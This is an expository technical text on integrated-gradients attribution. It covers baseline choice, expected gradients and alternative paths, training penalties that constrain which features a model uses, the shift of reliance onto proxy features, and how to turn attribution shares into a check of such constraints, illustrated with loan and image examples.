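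Researchers disagree about using a black image as the baseline. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend it because people and networks both read an image as pixel values measured from zero. They also point out that an object detector given a black image still produces boxes and class scores. The attributions then explain how the scores for the actual image differ from these baseline scores, which the developer should report. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

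Using the dataset mean as the baseline helps with binary features, because a flag of 0 or 1 never equals an average between them. If a tenth of applicants have defaulted, the flag in the example above gets an attribution of 0.08 for a clean record and −0.72 for a past default. But the mean may describe a case that never occurs. No applicant has 0.1 of a default, and the average of many photographs is a uniform grey. With the dataset minimum as the baseline, no feature can be below its baseline value, so a negative attribution always means that the score fell, on average, as the feature rose. However, the minimum may combine the youngest age with the lowest income and the smallest debt, which may not match any real person.

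A random baseline doesn't consistently miss any one colour, but in any single draw some pixels will nearly match the input and get little attribution, so Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging over many draws. They also consider setting each pixel to the permitted value farthest from the input. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information badly. A blurred copy represents it better, but blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas get little attribution. This matters if the excluded feature is a clear sky or a plain studio background.

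A developer can test which baseline works best, but a test that removes pixels must replace them with something, which again raises the question of which baseline to use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored IG's pixel rankings on 500 photographs by restoring and removing the top-ranked pixels and recording how the network responded. IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean and 0.304 with a blurred copy. In a similar test by Sturmfels and colleagues, the blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline.

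*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) examines a counterfactual baseline for medical data. This baseline is the patient's own record, altered in as few features as possible to get a neutral prediction. Only the altered features then receive attribution. This makes the baseline risky for checking whether a model depends on a particular feature, because the procedure that generates the counterfactual also determines which features get zero attribution.

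### Baselines for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's output has no slope with respect to a token itself, so the developer applies IG to the embeddings and adds up the attributions of each token's numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a baseline in which every embedding is zero. Usually no token has that embedding, so it never appears in training and the network's response to it can be arbitrary. Another possible baseline is the padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length. Padding does appear in training, but often with a mask that keeps it out of the computation, so the response to unmasked padding can be just as arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase of the sentence as a possible baseline, which gives zero attribution to any word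 that keeps its place in the paraphrase.

IG also loses its implementation invariance when it is applied to embeddings. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) note in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions if their embeddings differ. For example, a programmer could add the same vector to every embedding and have the next layer subtract it. The output would stay the same for every text, but the zero vector would now be a different baseline.

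### Two baselines that reverse a ranking

Suppose a lender's model computes an applicant's score as 0.02 times their income plus 0.04 times the average income in their postcode, both in thousands of dollars. The lender has tried to constrain the model to use income more than postcode. One applicant earns 90 and lives in a postcode with an average of 70. In the lender's records, each feature has a mean of 60, the lowest income is 20 and the lowest postcode average is 30.

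| Baseline | Attribution to income | Attribution to postcode | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values (20, 30) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 53% |
| Means (60, 60) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |

Postcode ranks first when the baseline is the lowest values and second when it is the means. The model is linear, so neither numerical error nor the shape of the path affects either ranking. Both rows are correct, because the applicant's postcode is much richer than the poorest one but only a little richer than average. A lender who wants to know why this applicant scored higher than a typical one should use the means. Either baseline is enough to show that the score depends on postcode at all, because both attributions are nonzero.

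### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with the training data. Their method, expected gradients, is the average of IG over all the training examples as baselines:

EGᵢ(*x*) = E [(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))]

Here E is the average over baselines *x*′ drawn from the data and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Computing a full integral for every baseline would be slow, so the method samples both at once:

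1. Draw a training example *x*′ and a random α.
2. Compute the gradient at the blended input *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) and multiply each slope by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ.
3. Repeat this *k* times and average the results.

The attributions from expected gradients sum to the score minus the average score over the training data, up to sampling error. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their images, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients satisfies completeness less closely than IG because it averages over baselines as well as along the line. Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients to require little enough computation for use during training, where one sample per example can be enough.

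In the digit experiment, expected gradients did reveal the corner, because a black corner differs from the brighter corners of other training images and can therefore get credit. But attributions can still cancel to zero. For a linear model, expected gradients equals IG with the mean as the baseline, so a feature at its mean gets zero. The contributions from examples below the mean cancel those from examples above it. A developer can prevent this by computing IG separately for each baseline and averaging the absolute values, but these averages no longer sum to the difference in scores.

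The evidence that expected gradients is more accurate than IG is mixed. Erion and colleagues compared the two on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored better on 17, mostly by small margins such as 3.73 to 3.67. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) tested how much attributions change when the input changes slightly. On three tabular datasets, expected gradients was two to six times less stable than IG with a mean baseline, though sampling noise may explain part of the difference.

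The developer still has to choose which examples to draw from. Baselines drawn from refused applicants compare the applicant with those who were refused, while baselines drawn from all applicants compare the applicant with the whole pool. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead samples baselines along the line between a first baseline and the input. This does not remove the blind spot, because a feature with the same value in the first baseline and the input has that value at every point between them.

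### Points that resemble no training data

Even when the baseline and the input are both real examples, the line between them can pass through inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint between a tenant with no mortgage and an owner with a large one is a tenant with a mortgage half as large. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same problem for models of physical systems, where the line between two possible states may cross states that make no physical sense.

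Training fits the function to the data, so its slopes away from the data are largely accidental, but IG counts them in full. Murphy and Shrestha tested a function with a single bump, which they moved in a circle around the baseline while recording the attributions at one fixed input. The bump stayed far from the input, but IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input. On 100 photographs, they also found that most of IG's attribution came from the early part of the line, far from the input, which fits the saturation that Sundararajan and colleagues measured.

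This makes a nonzero attribution weaker evidence in a check. The model does depend on the excluded feature, but possibly only for inputs that no applicant will ever submit, and a lender might reasonably tolerate that dependence.

Some models accept only discrete feature values, so there is no straight line of valid inputs from the baseline to the input. Niwarthana and colleagues studied a Parkinson's disease classifier in which each genetic feature is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2). The network has a separate embedding for each value and none for 0.5, so the integrated gradients path has to run between embeddings. The researchers found that the gradients were large and variable in regions with no data.

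### Other paths

One response is to replace the straight path from the baseline to the input. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Guided IG as moving the features with the smallest slopes first, to avoid steep and noisy regions. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Manifold IG uses a second network, trained to generate images, to keep the intermediate images realistic. But according to Salek and Enguehard, Manifold IG also requires retraining the classifier on that network's reconstructions, which makes it unsuitable for checking a model the developer is about to deploy.

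For text, discretized IG replaces each intermediate embedding with that of a real token, but it does this one token at a time, so the combination of tokens may be unrealistic. Niwarthana and colleagues address this problem for genetic data by routing the path through the complete genotypes of people in the training set, along the shortest chain of similar people. The segments between these genotypes are still artificial, and if no suitable chain exists, the method uses a direct line instead. When they removed and restored the highest-ranked variants, their method did better than both IG and discretized IG.

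A bent path can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature that starts and ends at the same value. Take *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The straight path gives both features an attribution of zero. A path that raises *x*₂ to 1, then raises *x*₁ to 1, then lowers *x*₂ to 0 gives *x*₁ an attribution of 1 and *x*₂ an attribution of −1. Niwarthana and colleagues regard this as a defect and restrict their paths to prevent it. But the nonzero attribution to *x*₂ can be useful for checking a constraint, because *f* does depend on *x*₂.

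Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic IG looks for a path that avoids regions where the score changes steeply. For photographs, it starts with the straight line and uses an optimiser to shift the points. On 100 photographs with a black baseline, they masked the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the probability of the class. Averaged over different amounts of masking, the drop was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. They give no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG also highlighted the black jets. It took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for IG. The developer has to set how strongly the path avoids steep regions and how fast the optimiser moves, and the ends of the path can drift away from the baseline and the input.

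Salek and Enguehard also state a theorem that on a true path of least resistance the attributions never cancel, so their absolute values add up to the size of the change in the score. The theorem cannot hold for every model. For *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the score changes by only 1.

Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG replaces each point on the path with a distribution of inputs and explains the model's average output over that distribution. For images, the distribution begins as random noise around the dataset mean and shrinks to slight noise around the input. For tabular data, it begins as values drawn from the training records and narrows towards the applicant's values. The early averages reduce the influence of any single odd region. In the test with the moving bump, the effect was weaker but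 did not disappear.

Murphy and Shrestha ranked the pixels in 1,000 photographs by their positive attributions for a standard classifier, then compared the effects of restoring and removing them. Reveal-IG scored 0.234, Guided IG 0.104 and IG 0.076. They also tested whether the attributions of random groups of pixels predicted the effect of removing each group. Reveal-IG scored 0.080 and IG 0.020, both far below the perfect score of 1. The results on tabular data were less clear. Reveal-IG was more stable than IG on all three datasets, but on housing data IG was slightly better at predicting which features raise the output and which lower it.

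The method took about seven times as long as IG on images and nearly a thousand times as long on tabular data. The developer chooses the type of noise and how narrow the cloud is at the end, instead of choosing a baseline. The attributions sum to a change in the average output around the input, which may differ from the output itself. The clouds vary each feature independently, so they still contain feature values that never occur together.

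With some new paths, the choice of baseline matters less. Kim and colleagues use a path that adds the broad structure of an image first and its detail later. Their method scored between 0.314 and 0.345 across the three baselines, while IG ranged from 0.156 to 0.304. But their method has a setting for how far the stages overlap, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the score on photographs of pets from 0.52 to 0.36.

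### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. A study should state the value of its baseline or, if it uses many baselines, which data they came from and how many it drew. It should also state the shape of the path and the number of steps. A study that samples should add its random seeds and an estimate of the variance. In their example for an image classifier, the baseline is a copy of the image blurred over 30 pixels, and the path is a straight line with 200 steps. The numerical error is below 1%, measured against a run with 2,000 steps.

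Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if a researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the only correct one. Meeting those conditions is not enough for a pass-or-fail check, because a developer who tries several baselines can report the one that passes. The developer should fix the baseline before computing any attributions, and state what zero means after preprocessing and how many test inputs share the baseline's value for the designated or excluded feature. Repeating the check with a second baseline shows how much the result depends on the first. For the applicant above, the lender would report that postcode's share is 40% when the baseline is the means of the training records and 53% when it is their lowest values.

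## How training constrains which features a model uses

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. In the loan example, a model that uses income and a model that uses postcode have the same loss, so ordinary training can produce either. A developer can prevent the model from using postcode by deleting it from the input. A developer can instead add a penalty to the loss that grows with the model's use of postcode, but the trained model will still use postcode if that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Developers can also add data, such as copies of each record with a different postcode and the same label.

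### Penalising the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the slope of the output in each excluded feature. For training examples *n*, classes *k* and features *d*, their loss is

*L* = Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d × ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss for a classifier. The label *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₙₖ is the model's probability for that class, so the term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ.

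The middle term is the training constraint. *A* is a mask of zeros and ones, in which the developer enters 1 wherever feature *d* should not matter for example *n*. The term sums the squared slopes for all the marked features, and λ₁ weights the sum. Since the mask has a separate row for each example, the excluded features can differ between examples, as when a scanner mark appears in different places on different X-rays. A row of zeros leaves its example unconstrained.

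Ross and colleagues used log probabilities because these performed best in practice. With two classes, the slope in the middle term is (1 − 2*p*) times the slope of *z*, where *z* is the difference between the two logits and *p* = σ(*z*). The slope of *z* therefore enters the penalty almost in full when the prediction is confident, with *p* near 0 or 1, but an example with *p* = 0.5 adds nothing, however steeply *z* rises with the excluded feature.

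They decided against requiring large slopes in the designated features because many good models have small slopes in relevant features when the input is far from the boundary between classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large the slopes should be. Saturation, for example, can make the slope of an important feature zero. By contrast, the right slope for an excluded feature is always zero. However, the penalty never requires the model to use any feature. A model that ignores both income and postcode has no penalty, and only the first term of the loss encourages it to use income.

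The developer also has to choose λ₁, usually by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails when the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, a tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the model did no better than guessing.

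### Switching a model from one rule to another

Their simplest experiment used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In every image of the first class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. Images of the second class satisfied neither rule, so a network could classify perfectly using either rule alone. Without a constraint, the network used the corners every time they trained it. When they marked the corners in the mask, it used the top row instead.

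Switching the network from one rule to the other required masks for about a thousand images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some images with masks. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks, the network used a mixture of both rules. Partial failure was therefore common, and measuring accuracy could not detect it because both rules gave correct answers.

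Their next dataset, Decoy MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's brightness is 255 − 25*y* in the training images, where *y* is the digit, and random in the test images, so it works as a shortcut only during training. On the ordinary digits, their network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% and 55%. When they masked the squares, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

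One test on tabular data joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements from breast tumours, so that both sets of features predicted the class. A network trained on the combined data was right 92% of the time on average, but only 81% when the iris features were removed from the test data. When the network was trained with a penalty on the iris features, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

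*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeated the digit experiment with a different network. The gradient penalty raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same accuracy as a network trained without the squares. On photographs of skin lesions, the penalty changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

The penalty depends on the excluded feature having input values of its own, as the grey square does. In a dataset called ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in testing. The same pixels carry both colour and shape, so no mask over pixels can separate them. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) compared several penalties on both datasets:

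| Training | Test accuracy, Decoy MNIST | Test accuracy, ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients penalty | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| Penalty on groups of features | 97.2% | 31.0% |

The networks scored 0.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, because they relied on colour, which now almost always indicated the wrong digit. Even with the best penalty, networks misread most of the digits.

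### What a gradient penalty leaves free

The gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training examples. Suppose the excluded feature is a flag *s* that is always 0 or 1 in the data, and the trained score contains the term *s*²(3 − 2*s*). Its slope is 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is zero at 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero for every applicant, but changing the flag from 0 to 1 still raises the score by 1. IG with a baseline of 0 gives the flag an attribution of 1 for any applicant who has it, because IG integrates the slope from 0 to 1.

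Continuous features have the same problem. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows a classifier whose boundary is flat in the excluded feature near every training point but bends between those points. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that the penalty protects against changes in the excluded feature only if the developer also forces the model to be smooth, which can reduce accuracy. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises the largest slope within a small distance of each example.

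### Penalising the attributions

Erion and colleagues proposed a more general loss:

*L* = prediction loss + λ Ω(Φ)

Φ stands for the attributions of all features on all training examples. Ω, called an attribution prior, is any differentiable function that turns these attributions into a single number. The gradient penalty is the case where Φ is the gradient and Ω sums its squared values in the marked places.

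Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, put IG into the loss. Their classifier estimated the probability that a Wikipedia comment was toxic, and it had learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity. They gave each token a target *t*ᵢ and penalised the squared distance of its attribution *a*ᵢ from the target:

*L* = prediction loss + λ Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

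The target attribution was 0 for identity words. For every other token, the target equaled the token's own attribution, so those tokens added nothing to the penalty. The predicted probability that "I am gay" was toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, close to the 0.144 for "I am straight". The average attribution to "gay" over the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000. In the unconstrained model, the tokens with embeddings closest to that of "gay" were mostly insults. After training with the penalty, the closest was the padding token, which suggests that the model treated the word much like an empty position.

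Liu and Avci also used targets to make the model rely on chosen words, an approach Ross and colleagues had rejected for gradients. The size of the target is easier to choose with integrated gradients because the attributions sum to a difference between two probabilities. They set a target attribution of 1 for each word on a list of toxic words and trained on small samples of the data. With 5% of the comments, the average attribution to "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Accuracy improved greatly with 1% and 5% of the data, but the benefit shrank with more data because the model learned to use these words without help. The targets were not always achievable, because the attributions cannot sum to more than 1. If a comment contains two toxic words, both can reach 1 only if other words get negative attributions.

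The main drawback of using IG in a loss is that it slows training. Liu and Avci used 50 points on the line for each comment, and training took 30 minutes instead of one. With 10 points, it took six minutes, but the numerical error was larger.

Expected gradients takes much less computation. With one sample per training example, it adds a single gradient computation to each training step. A one-sample estimate is very noisy, but the errors tend to average out over thousands of steps. The noise also adds to a squared penalty, whose average is the square of the true attribution plus the variance of the estimate. That average reaches zero only if the slope in the excluded feature is zero at essentially every sampled point, whereas a penalty on IG itself can also reach zero when positive and negative slopes cancel.

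Erion and colleagues used their method mainly for constraints that do not name a feature:

- **Smoothness.** They penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On small colour photographs with heavy added noise, this more than doubled accuracy, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty kept it at 92.5% and gave only a modest improvement on noisy images.
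- **Related genes.** They penalised differences between the attributions of genes that work together. This improved predictions of how leukaemia patients would respond to drugs. Replacing the real network of genes with a random one removed the benefit, and so did applying the penalty to plain gradients.
- **Sparsity.** They rewarded models that gave most of the attribution to a few features. With only 100 patients to train on, this predicted ten-year survival better than the other penalties they tried.

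A sparsity constraint limits how many features a model uses but does not determine which ones. A lender who applied it to the loan data could get a model that used only postcode.

Their smoothness penalty could also be lowered just by shrinking the logits. If a network multiplies all its logits by 0.1, every attribution shrinks by a factor of ten, and so do the differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions, but the top-ranked class stays the same. They prevented this by dividing each image's attributions by their standard deviation. A penalty on the size of an excluded feature's attribution has the same weakness, because shrinking all the logits reduces the attribution without changing its share of the total. The prediction loss limits this shrinking, since it rises when correct predictions become less confident.

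Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, made IG cheap by changing the network. Each layer of a typical network adds a constant, called a bias term, to its weighted sums. Without these constants, a network built from ReLUs and similar components satisfies *f*(α*x*) = α*f*(*x*) for every α ≥ 0. The slope is then the same all the way along the line from zero to the input, so the average slope equals the slope at the input:

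IGᵢ(*x*) = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Without the constants, one gradient gives the exact attribution. Removing them lowered the top-five accuracy of three image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the survival experiment, expected gradients needed about 32 samples per example to match their method. On a large image classifier, using that many samples took about 130 times as long. The method requires a baseline of zero, so the penalty does not act on features whose value is zero.

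### Equalising attributions across groups

A lender may want a model to judge men and women in the same way, whichever features it uses. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, turned this aim into a penalty:

1. For each label, compute the average feature values of each group, for example men who repaid and women who repaid.
2. For each training example, compute IG twice, using the averages for the two groups with the same label as baselines.
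3. Scale each list of attributions to length 1 and measure the distance *V* between the two lists.

The full loss is

*L* = prediction loss + λ_ig × average *V* + λ_fair × fairness loss

where the fairness loss measures how far the error rates differ between the groups. With 8 or 16 points on each line, training takes roughly 8 or 16 times as long as usual. On a German credit dataset, the disparity *V* fell from 0.190 to 0.066. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it fell from 0.193 to 0.034. Predictive performance did not fall on either dataset.

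In a separate test on COMPAS, the IG penalty appeared to contribute less. The penalty alone reduced *V* by 6%, from 0.030 to 0.028, and the penalty and fairness loss together reduced *V* by 24%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the unconstrained network in this test already had a lower disparity than the full method achieved in the main comparison.

This penalty also doesn't determine which features the model uses. Suppose a linear model uses only postcode. After scaling, postcode has an attribution of 1 or −1 and every other feature has 0. If an applicant's postcode average is above the averages for both groups, or below both, the two lists are identical and *V* is zero. A model that depends entirely on postcode could therefore have almost no disparity.

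### Removing the feature

Deleting a feature from the input is a hard constraint. Its attribution is zero by construction, so there is nothing left to check for that feature. A penalty gives no such guarantee. In a linear model, suppose the excluded feature is independent of the others, has a variance of 1 and would get a weight of β without a constraint. With a squared penalty, training chooses the weight *b* that minimises (β − *b*)² + λ*b*², which is

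*b* = β / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the model keeps half the weight, and with λ = 9 it keeps a tenth, but no finite λ reduces the weight to zero. In the loan example, any positive penalty on postcode alone moves all the weight to income, because this does not reduce accuracy. A penalty therefore works best when the data do not distinguish between the features, and worst when the excluded feature adds information that the others lack.

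Ross and colleagues still preferred a penalty to deletion because people make mistakes when they mark which parts of an input to exclude, and deletion would remove anything useful that they marked by accident. Liu and Avci compared the two approaches. For deletion, they replaced every identity word with one shared token, so the input showed that a comment mentioned some identity but not which one. They tested the models on the Wikipedia comments and on artificial sentences that used each identity word in the same contexts.

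| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.728 | 0.885 |
| Shared token | 0.607 | 0.930 |
| IG penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 |

F1 combines the share of toxic comments the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The shared token made the model fairer but worse at its task, perhaps because it also removed useful information. The penalty improved both measures.

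Hard constraints work in some cases where penalties fail. In ColorMNIST, for example, turning every coloured pixel white would remove the colour and keep the shape. But the developer has to know how to separate colour from shape, and few shortcuts in photographs are that simple to remove.

### Moves to proxies

Neither deletion nor a penalty stops the model from using a proxy. Take a linear model of repayment with two standardised features, ethnicity and postcode, which have a correlation of ρ. If their weights are β_e and β_p, deleting ethnicity and retraining changes the weight of postcode to

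β_p + ρβ_e

With β_e = 0.5, β_p = 0 and ρ = 0.8, postcode goes from having no effect to having a weight of 0.4.

Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, observed a shift of this kind in a neural network. They trained it on a thousand German bank customers to predict credit risk from age, job, loan amount, loan duration and gender. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of IG, and divided each feature's importance by the largest one, so that the model could not satisfy the constraint by shrinking everything. Their penalty is zero up to a chosen limit *c* and then rises in proportion to the excess:

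penalty = max(*I* − *c*, 0) / (1 − *c*)

Without a constraint, gender was the third most important feature, after duration and amount. With a limit of zero on gender, its importance disappeared and other features, such as job, became more important. Picchiotti and Gori then also penalised the other features, each in proportion to its correlation with gender. Age, which had a correlation of 0.16 with gender, became less important.

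Another test of the same approach used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with race as the excluded feature. With a large enough penalty, changing a person's race had no effect on the prediction. White and non-white people still got favourable predictions at different rates, because the model used features correlated with race. Penalising those features as well reduced the difference further. In a comparison with other methods, the combined penalties gave an AUC of 0.810, against 0.809 for the unconstrained model. Among people with the same true income class, they cut the average gap between the groups from 0.104 to 0.063. Deleting race lowered the AUC to 0.781 and left a gap of 0.080.

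Checking each feature's correlation with gender separately can miss a proxy formed by several features. Job, age and loan amount might each be weakly correlated with gender but predict it well together. The rule must also use the absolute value of the correlation, because a negative correlation would otherwise turn the penalty into a reward for using the feature.

A developer can find out in advance which alternative rules a model could learn from a dataset. Ross and colleagues trained a model, masked the features with the largest gradients, trained a new model and repeated the process. On the small colour images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, because the data contained only two rules. On the iris and tumour data, later models had smaller gradients for the iris features and did better when those features were missing,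 although the procedure had no information about which features were misleading. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy, but by the last round the network had begun to use the grey squares again for some images.

### Suppressing features the model should use

A constraint can also stop a model from using information the developer wanted it to use. Liu and Avci note that their classifier ignores identity words even when a comment uses one as an insult. Their penalty applies to a word wherever it appears, so it treats harmless and hostile uses alike.

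*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies a harder situation, in which the developer does not know which feature is the shortcut. It considers a linear model with features *C* that the developer has identified as relevant, other relevant features *U* that the developer has not identified, and a shortcut *S* mixed in with *U*. The developer cannot tell *U* and *S* apart, so penalises the weights on both. The paper compares several penalties, including L1 (the sum of the absolute weights), L2 (the sum of the squared weights) and a causal penalty that divides each squared weight by an estimate of the feature's effect on the outcome.

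L1 can move weight onto the shortcut. Suppose that *S* = δ_c*C* + δ_u*U*, with both coefficients positive. The condition that Hong and colleagues derive for L1 to remove the shortcut is

δ_c + δ_u ≤ 1

One unit of weight on the shortcut *S* replaces δ_c units on *C* and δ_u units on *U*. If δ_c + δ_u > 1 and the penalty applies to all the weights, using the shortcut incurs a smaller penalty than using the features it imitates. In one experiment, a single shortcut carried information about two unlabelled features, and the L1 penalty put the weight on the shortcut.

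An L2 penalty can increase the weight on the shortcut, although they also state that it never does. Let *U* and *S* be standardised with a correlation of 0.8, and let the outcome equal *U*. Ordinary least squares gives *U* a weight of 1 and *S* a weight of 0. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 gives them 0.40 and 0.24, because spreading weight over two similar features reduces the sum of squared weights. The proof shows that L2 shrinks certain combinations of the weights, not that it shrinks each one. In their experiments, L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut was correlated with the unlabelled features.

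Those experiments used artificial data in which the correct weights were known. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known features, every penalty removed it, since the model could get the same information from *C* without being penalised. When the shortcut was correlated with the unlabelled features, or was a noisy copy of the outcome, only the causal penalty worked. But the researchers had given that penalty an estimated effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so they had already specified which feature the model should ignore.

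The penalties worked less well in a neural network, where Hong and colleagues applied them only to the first layer's weights. There, they failed even for a shortcut correlated only with the known features. Hong and colleagues suggest that the network's depth weakens the penalty. For example, the first layer's weights can shrink while the next layer's grow, leaving the function unchanged. A penalty on gradients or attributions avoids this particular problem because it depends on the slopes of the whole function.

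On real data, the outcome depended on how the shortcut was related to the other features. With coloured digits, a separate network had extracted colour as its own feature, and a penalty of suitable strength stopped the model from using it. When the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, the shortcut was the presence of negation words such as "not". Penalties strong enough to reduce the weight on negation also made the model worse at the task.

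## Turning attributions into a check of the constraint

IG returns a separate number for every feature of every input, which comes to 784,000 numbers for a thousand images of 28 by 28 pixels. To judge whether the constraint worked, the developer has to combine these numbers into one figure and compare it with a limit. Some common ways of combining them hide a model's dependence on the excluded feature.

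### The procedure

1. Choose the score to explain. For a classifier with two classes, this is the difference between the two logits.
2. Choose the baseline, which can decide the result by itself, and a second one for comparison.
3. Choose the test inputs.
4. Set a limit: the largest share of the attribution that the excluded features may have, or the smallest share that the designated features must have.
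5. Train several constrained models and several control models, which differ from the constrained ones only in lacking the constraint. Within each group, vary only the random seed.
6. Compute IG for every model on the same inputs with the same baselines, using enough steps that the attributions stop changing.
7. Add up the absolute attributions to the designated features, to the excluded features and to all features, and compute the shares.
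8. Compute confidence intervals for the shares, and compare them with the limit and with the control models.

The developer has to set the limit before seeing the attributions, because a developer who already knows that postcode has a share of 14% could justify setting it at 15% so that the model passes.

The test inputs should include cases in which the designated and excluded features disagree. Take the score *f* = *x*₁ + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − 1), where *x*₁ is income and *x*₂ is the postcode average, both standardised. This model uses postcode only when the area is much richer than the applicant. With the means as the baseline, postcode gets an attribution of exactly zero for an applicant whose income equals the local average, because *x*₁ = *x*₂ along the whole path from the baseline and the ReLU stays at zero. A lender who tested only typical applicants would therefore miss the model's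 use of postcode. For a poor applicant from a rich area, with *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = 2, the attributions to income and postcode are −1/3 and 4/3, so postcode has 80% of the total absolute attribution.

### The share of attribution

For a group of features *G* and test inputs *x*⁽¹⁾, *x*⁽²⁾ and so on, the share of attribution is

*S*(*G*) = [Σₙ Σ_(*i* in *G*) |IGᵢ(*x*⁽ⁿ⁾)|] / [Σₙ Σⱼ |IGⱼ(*x*⁽ⁿ⁾)|]

The numerator sums the absolute attributions to the group over all inputs, and the denominator sums the absolute attributions to every feature. *TriGuard* (2025) also divides absolute IG values by their total, but for single inputs, to measure how concentrated the attributions are. In the loan example, *f* = *w x*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂ and the two features are equally spread. With the means as the baseline, the share of postcode is 1 − *w* for any *w* between 0 and 1, so it differs between the models that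 we could not distinguish by their accuracy.

Averaging the signed attributions would be useless here. With the means as the baseline, a feature's differences from its baseline value average to zero over the data, so postcode's average attribution is zero even when *w* = 0 and the model uses only postcode.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel within a single input. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines "relevance mass accuracy" as the attribution inside a marked region divided by the attribution in the whole image. That formula suits maps whose values are all positive. If the lender's model described earlier has attributions of 1 for income, 3 for postcode and −3 for rent, the formula gives income a share of 100%, because postcode and rent cancel. Income's share of the absolute attributions is only 14%.

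The order of adding and dividing also affects the result. Suppose one applicant is close to the baseline and has attributions of 0.01 to income and 0.09 to postcode, while a second has 2.0 and 0.2. Adding first and then dividing, as in the formula above, gives postcode a share of 13%. Computing each applicant's share and then averaging gives almost 50%, because both applicants count equally even though neither feature changed the first applicant's score much. The average of shares is useful for finding unusual applicants, but a limit on it means something different from a limit on the share given by the formula.

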